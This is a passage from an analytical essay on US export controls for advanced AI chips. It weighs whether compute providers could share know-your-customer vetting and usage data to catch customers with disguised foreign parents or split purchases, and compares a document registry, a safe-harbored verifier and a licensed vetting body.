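The data center also has to know what the start-up will do with the chips, because the license requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. This is hard to verify. Some providers offer "confidential compute", which technically prevents them from seeing a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested looking at chip-hours and at how the customer wants its chips connected, since both tend to vary with purpose. These clues might help a provider distinguish training a model from running one, but they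 would be less useful for determining whether the model is a recommender system.

Other export rules require related checks. Since November 2023, according to Mondaq, firms have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a listed country, wherever the company is. A January 2026 rule, published in the Federal Register, sets conditions for licenses to export certain AI chips. The buyer must have KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users with ties to particular countries. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* names those countries as Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

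The Affiliates Rule extends export restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. The government suspended the rule, but in August 2026 Parker Poe expected it to return that November (*New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks*, 2026).

| Situation | What the firm must find out | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A US cloud provider opens an account for a foreign customer | Who the customer is | Proposed in 2024, not final by April 2026 |
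| A firm sends advanced chips to a company abroad | Headquarters and ultimate parent | In force since November 2023 |
| An exporter seeks a license under the January 2026 rule | The buyer's KYC procedures and certain remote users | A condition of the license |
| An overseas data center rents out significant compute | Headquarters, ultimate parent, capacity and purpose | In force since 19 November 2026 |
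| A firm exports to a company that listed parties may own | The owners and the size of their stakes | Suspended, with a return expected in November 2026 |

### Who answers for a missed parent

The November rule requires a license if the party exporting or transferring the chips has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. If a data center starts renting to the Dublin start-up after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get the license. Data centers that were already serving such customers must get a license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions".

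A provider that checked a customer properly and was deceived may therefore have a defense, but it cannot protect itself by refusing to check. The 2024 proposal defined knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials could infer from willful blindness. Export law uses a similar definition.

The rules on shipping chips are stricter. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement* describes strict liability for sending advanced chips to a company with a Chinese headquarters, even if the company is in another country. Under the Affiliates Rule, lack of knowledge is no defense, although it can affect the size of the penalty, and civil penalties can reach $374,474 (DLA Piper, 2025). Foreign data centers may be liable even if a restricted user reaches them through a tenant or sub-tenant, according to the National Law Review. A provider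 that rents to resellers therefore needs to know the resellers' customers too.

In its summary of the November rule, the bureau assigns due diligence to data centers, foundries and chip exporters, and mentions neither reliance on another firm's checks nor an industry consortium. The exemptions in the 2024 proposal might have allowed for a shared vetting body, if the Secretary had chosen to use them that way. In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) wrote that "bona fide operators" of data centers who otherwise followed the export rules did not have to cease ongoing activity. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* discusses this passage under the heading "Safe Harbor?". Even if the passage does create a safe harbor, it protects an operator's existing business, which is different from excusing a mistake in another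 firm's customer check.

Providers can use their comments on the November rule, which are due by 19 January 2027, to ask for a reliance clause. Until they get one, a provider that uses a pool should assume it will be held responsible for the pool's mistakes.

### From application to verdict

Egan and Heim proposed that compute providers share information to catch customers who evade the rules. They did not propose a single body to vet customers for all providers, so the following steps are hypothetical.

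The Dublin start-up applies to the Finnish data center, which refers the start-up to the pool. The start-up uploads its certificate of incorporation, its ownership chart, the names of its directors and owners, and a statement of how it will use the chips. The pool's staff compare the chart with company registers in Ireland and the Cayman Islands and ask for evidence where no public register exists. They follow each chain of ownership to its end, record where the company at the top has its headquarters, and screen everyone they find against US restricted lists.

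The data center also tells the pool how much capacity the start-up has ordered. The pool looks for other orders from the same company or the same owners and adds them up. Depending on its design, it might then send back the documents alone, a set of verified facts, or a verdict that the start-up needs a license.

The pool needs to be able to report "unknown" as well as yes or no, because it will not be able to trace the owners of some customers. DLA Piper advises firms to take seriously any case in which they cannot determine the owners, even if they have found no listed owner. The providers or the government would have to agree in advance what happens after an "unknown" result.

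If the provider accepts the start-up, it keeps counting the start-up's chip-hours and tells the pool about large changes. A new owner or a bigger order triggers a new check. The pool has to keep both ownership records and usage figures current to catch a customer who splits its purchases, whereas a bank's ownership file stays useful even if nobody updates the payments data.

### The customer who buys from three providers

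US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Some customers responded by splitting their transactions between days or banks, a practice called structuring, which is now a crime. Egan and Heim expected some compute customers to do the same.

Suppose the law requires each provider to report any customer whose compute purchases reach a certain threshold. A customer that needs 2.4 times the threshold could buy 0.8 times the threshold from each of three providers, and none of them would have to report it. If the providers pooled their records, they would find the total of 2.4 and report the customer. With *n* providers that don't share records, a customer can buy almost *n* times the threshold without any of them having to report it.

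To solve this problem, the pool has to share usage figures as well as identity documents. With documents alone, all three providers could hold a complete file on the customer, with every owner verified, and each would still know only about its own 0.8. Usage figures alone would not be enough, because the customer could buy through three companies with different names. These would look like three unrelated customers at 0.8 each unless the pool had traced the companies to the same owner.

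Providers would need to share only some customers' figures. Egan and Heim recommended warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. If providers sent the pool figures only for customers above 50%, the pool would still receive all three purchases, each at 80% of the threshold. To buy the same total while staying below 50% at each provider, the customer would need at least five providers. Lowering the trigger to 20% would raise the minimum to 13, but the pool would receive information on many more ordinary customers.

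The pool also has to add up the right quantity. If the customer makes its three purchases in spring, summer and autumn, its calculations total 2.4 times the threshold, but it never has more than one provider's capacity at a time. A limit on capacity would therefore miss this customer, even though a limit on total calculations would catch it.

The November rule counts capacity at a single data center or across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer that connected its three data centers to train one model might meet this definition. If it ran a separate job at each, it probably would not, and a pool that reported the customer's total capacity might be reporting something lawful. A pool would therefore be most useful under a rule that counted a customer's purchases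 everywhere, which the November rule apparently does not do.

How often customers would split their purchases is uncertain. Egan and Heim pointed out that developers prefer one large, interconnected cluster, because training needs fast connections between chips. Orders this large also usually involve negotiations with a sales team. They expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it from the start. These are good reasons to think splitting a single training run is unattractive, but they apply less to work that divides easily, such as running a finished model for many users or testing many small ones. A customer with something to hide may also accept a slower training run.

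A high total also doesn't prove that a customer trained a model above the threshold. Developers usually run many experiments before a final training run, so Egan and Heim estimated that the compute a customer rents could be two to four times what the final run uses. A customer that rents 2.4 times the threshold may therefore have trained a model that used between 0.6 and 1.2 times the threshold. The pool's report would be a reason to ask the customer questions, much as a flag on Singapore's COSMIC is a reason for a bank to review a customer again.

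### Keeping a customer's plans secret

The Dublin start-up would probably object more to sharing its usage than its certificate of incorporation. If rivals learn that an AI developer has tripled the capacity it rents, they can guess that it is about to train a larger model, and perhaps when it will finish. Swift had an easier task with its registry, because the information that banks put on it was not very sensitive.

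Some of those rivals are the providers themselves. Google and Microsoft rent out compute and also develop AI models, so a developer may be renting from a competitor. Each provider already knows what a customer buys from it, and customers accept this when they rent. A pool that showed every provider all of a customer's compute purchases would reveal much more to competitors. Banks compete with each other for corporate customers, but a bank seldom competes with the customers themselves, such as an exporter of machine parts.

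Even an alert without figures can reveal something about competitors' sales. If a provider supplies a customer with 80% of the threshold amount and learns that the customer has passed the threshold, the provider knows that the customer buys at least 20% of that amount elsewhere. An operator that none of the providers controls could keep the totals to itself and send alerts only to the government. Providers would then learn less about their competitors, but they would be unable to act until the government told them to.

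Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Two providers could use it to discover that they share a customer. The basic version does not add up the customer's usage, so they would need an extended version or a trusted party to do the sum. Both lists must also identify the customer in the same way, so a customer using three company names would not match unless the providers compared its owners too.

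Antitrust law is another obstacle. US agencies have said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Egan and Heim found this somewhat encouraging and recommended that the government publish similar guidance for compute. The comparison is imperfect because a list of large orders, unlike a description of a computer virus, shows competitors who is buying and how much. The Nordic banks limited Invidem to commercially neutral facts for a similar reason.

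European data-protection law would cover information about the start-up's directors and owners, but not normally its chip-hours, so ownership data can be harder to share than usage data. Parker Poe warns that the GDPR and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit firms from obtaining the ownership data that the Affiliates Rule requires. Pooling does not remove that conflict, because a Shenzhen company that cannot legally give its shareholder list to a US provider probably cannot give it to the provider's agent either.

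### Penalties and disguised owners

The cost of a mistake varies enormously for a compute provider. Suppose relying on the pool saves a provider $20,000 per customer. If missing a customer's Chinese parent company cost only one penalty of $374,474, relying on the pool would save money on average as long as it raised the chance of a miss by less than about 5 percentage points. If the miss led the government to restrict the provider's supply of new chips, at a cost of $1 billion, that limit would fall to 0.002 percentage points.

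A cautious compliance department will worry more about losing access to chips than about fines, because a provider that cannot buy chips cannot compete for long. A safe harbor from fines alone would therefore do little to stop providers from re-checking customers. It would also have to protect the providers' access to chips, and a government that considers the customer a threat to national security has good reason to refuse that protection.

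Under the November rule's knowledge test, a provider that learns from the pool that its customer has a Chinese parent can no longer say it was deceived. Some providers might prefer to stay out of the pool for that reason. They would have less to gain by staying out if the rule treated refusal to use an available pool as willful blindness, but that would make membership close to compulsory.

The people trying to deceive the pool may also be more capable than most fraudsters. A company working for a foreign military can create a chain of owners years in advance and give each one real offices and staff. Egan and Heim note that FinCEN has had trouble enforcing its own rules against shell companies. Checking the customer's form against its certificate, as Swift does, would not reveal the company behind such a chain.

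A pool could afford better investigators than most providers. Parker Poe writes that no commercially available screening tool adds up ownership across different restricted lists. If a company on one list owns 30% of a start-up and a company on another list owns another 30%, neither owns half, but together they own 60%. A pool could build one tool to catch such cases for all its members.

The danger of a pool is that a customer that deceives it once can get past every provider. If each check had a 10% chance of missing a disguised parent company, and the checks were independent, a customer that needed compute from all three providers would have a 0.1% chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) of deceiving them all. With one shared check, its chance would be 10%. For a customer that needs only one provider, the shared check is safer, because separate checks give the customer three chances. Real checks are less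 independent, since all three providers may look at the same false ownership chart. Still, a pool that shares identity checks but not usage data could make splitting work across providers easier for the customers it is most important to stop.

### A standard that may not last

Compute providers should find it easier to agree on questions than the Nordic banks did, because the same US export rules apply to them wherever their data centers are, and one good ownership chart can provide the information needed for several of those rules. The ultimate-parent test depends on who is at the top of the chart, the Affiliates Rule on stakes that add up to half, and Egan and Heim's proposal on whether anyone owns 25% or exercises substantial control. If the chart lists every stake the pool can find, each provider can apply whichever test it needs.

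The greater risk is that the rules will change. The government published a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips in January 2025, announced that May that it would not enforce it, and formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule. The bureau kept its position on cloud computing for much longer before narrowing that as well. Invidem spent years agreeing on more than 200 data points. If a compute pool took as long to agree on a form, the rules the form was designed for might no longer exist by the time it was finished.

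When a rule is new, firms also have less evidence of what officials will accept. Between 1972 and 1985, US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, according to Egan and Heim. Compute providers do not yet know how the bureau will treat an honest mistake under the November rule. Until they do, they may reasonably keep their own files, which would raise the re-check rate in a pool's first years.

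### Why cheaper checks are a poor reason to pool

Excluding fixed costs, the break-even re-check rate is 50% if each customer has two providers and zero if each has one. Many customers would have only one if they trained their models on a single large cluster.

Suppose 100 customers are large enough to need vetting, the shareable part of each check costs $20,000, and the pool has fixed costs of $1 million a year.

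| Providers per customer | Yearly saving with full trust | With a 50% re-check rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$1 million | −$2 million |
| 2 | $1 million | −$1 million |
| 3 | $3 million | $0 |

With two providers per customer, the fixed costs lower the break-even re-check rate from 50% to 25%. If 80 of the customers used one provider and the other 20 used three, the pool would lose $0.2 million even with full trust, because it would save only $0.8 million before fixed costs.

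These sums are also small compared with the contracts. If a customer spends $50 million with a provider, a $20,000 check costs 0.04% of that revenue. Banks had thousands of ordinary companies to check and could hope to save a lot of labour by sharing the work. A compute provider with a few dozen very large customers can afford to investigate each one thoroughly, and probably wants to, since it also needs to know whether they can pay.

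A provider cannot buy data on how much compute its customer rents from other providers, which makes the case for a pool quite different from the case for Invidem or Singapore's project. A pool would be useful mostly for catching evasion, which benefits the public more than the members, so providers may have little commercial reason to pay for it.

### Getting the right providers to join

A compute pool would need few members to cover most of the market. Egan and Heim expected the scheme to affect only a few US providers, and named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as examples of well-resourced ones. If most of the large providers joined on the same day, the pool would not start out empty, a problem that hurt the vendors' utilities for banks.

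But a customer trying to avoid the pool will look for providers outside it. Suppose there are ten suitable providers and six of them join. If a customer buys 0.8 times the threshold from each of three providers chosen at random, there is a 67% chance that at least two are members, in which case the pool's records will show at least 1.6 times the threshold. A customer that knows who the members are can buy from three of the other four, and none of those purchases will appear in the pool's records.

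A service meant to catch evasion therefore needs mandatory membership, though voluntary membership is enough for one that saves honest customers time. The US government could require domestic providers by law to join. Abroad, it could make membership a condition of a chip license, adding to the conditions it already sets. In 2023 Egan and Heim cited an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide large enough for a major training run, though only a minority of them held AI chips. Most belonged to US companies. A license condition could reach many of the rest as long as their owners still wanted American chips, but chips already installed or made elsewhere would be harder to cover.

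### Three designs

Providers could choose among a document registry modelled on Swift's, a specialist verifier protected by a safe harbor, and a licensed body that issues verdicts on customers.

| Design | What the provider receives | Whether it sees split purchases | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document registry | The customer's papers | No | The provider |
| Verifier with a safe harbor | Checked facts about owners | If providers also report usage | The verifier, if the provider's reliance was reasonable |
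| Licensed body | A verdict on the customer | Yes, if the law makes all providers report usage | The body for its verdict, the provider for following it |

The registry's great advantage is that providers could probably start it under existing law. The Dublin start-up would upload its papers once and decide which providers could read them. Each provider would apply its own judgment and keep its own liability, so providers would have little to negotiate. The registry need not hold usage data, which removes the worst trade-secret problem. Providers would also lose little by abandoning it if the rules changed.

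A registry would do very little, however, to prevent evasion by the customers that worry the government. A company with a disguised parent can upload a false ownership chart as easily as a true one, and a record that several providers have accepted may look more trustworthy than it is. The savings would also be small because there are so few large customers, though a registry might still be worth building for smaller providers that lack a compliance department.

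A verifier would employ people to check the ownership chart. The best argument for using a verifier is expertise, because tracing a company from Dublin through the Cayman Islands to Shenzhen takes language skills and local knowledge that a small data center will not have. The safe harbor would give providers a reason to use the verifier's result instead of repeating the work, and the government could withdraw that protection from a provider that ignored an obvious warning.

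The January 2026 chip rule offers a model for keeping such a verifier independent. It requires an outside laboratory to test chips before export. According to Pillsbury, the laboratory must do the work in the United States, meet conflict-of-interest rules and not be controlled by a company headquartered in a listed country. It may test a sample it selects from each batch. A customer verifier could be held to the same ownership rules, and the government could re-check a random sample of its files. But measuring a chip's performance is much easier than detecting a person's hidden control of a company, so success in chip testing would not prove that the approach works for customers.

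As with any safe harbor, the verifier would have too little reason to check carefully, because other people would bear most of the harm if it missed a customer's parent company. Providers would also be paying the verifier, and they want their customers approved. A government that understood these problems might offer a safe harbor so narrow that providers kept doing their own checks.

A licensed body could go further because the law could require every provider to report usage to it. It would see all three purchases of 0.8, and officials could give it information about front companies that they would not give a private verifier. Providers would have little reason to repeat its work if they were bound to follow its verdict. In related parts of the chip trade, government officials already judge a firm once and other firms act on the result. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion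 of Validated End User Authorization* created a way for data-center operators that meet security conditions to be approved to receive advanced chips more easily. A government committee also approves chip designers and packaging companies, whose involvement can help overcome a presumption that a chip needs stricter controls (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The strongest objection is the damage a wrong verdict would do. As with Russia's shared ratings, an honest start-up that was refused could not get around the refusal by trying another provider. If the evidence came from an intelligence agency, an appeal might not help, because the start-up might never see what it had to disprove. The body would also hold a record of every large AI developer's computing plans, which foreign spies and competitors would very much want. European or Asian customers might not trust a US body with that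 record.

The shared body could avoid some of these problems by ruling only on whether a customer has an ultimate parent in a listed country and whether its combined usage exceeds the legal limit. Both are questions of fact, and a customer can contest them with share registers and invoices. Each provider would still judge for itself whether a customer is too risky to serve, so a start-up that one provider turned away could go to another.
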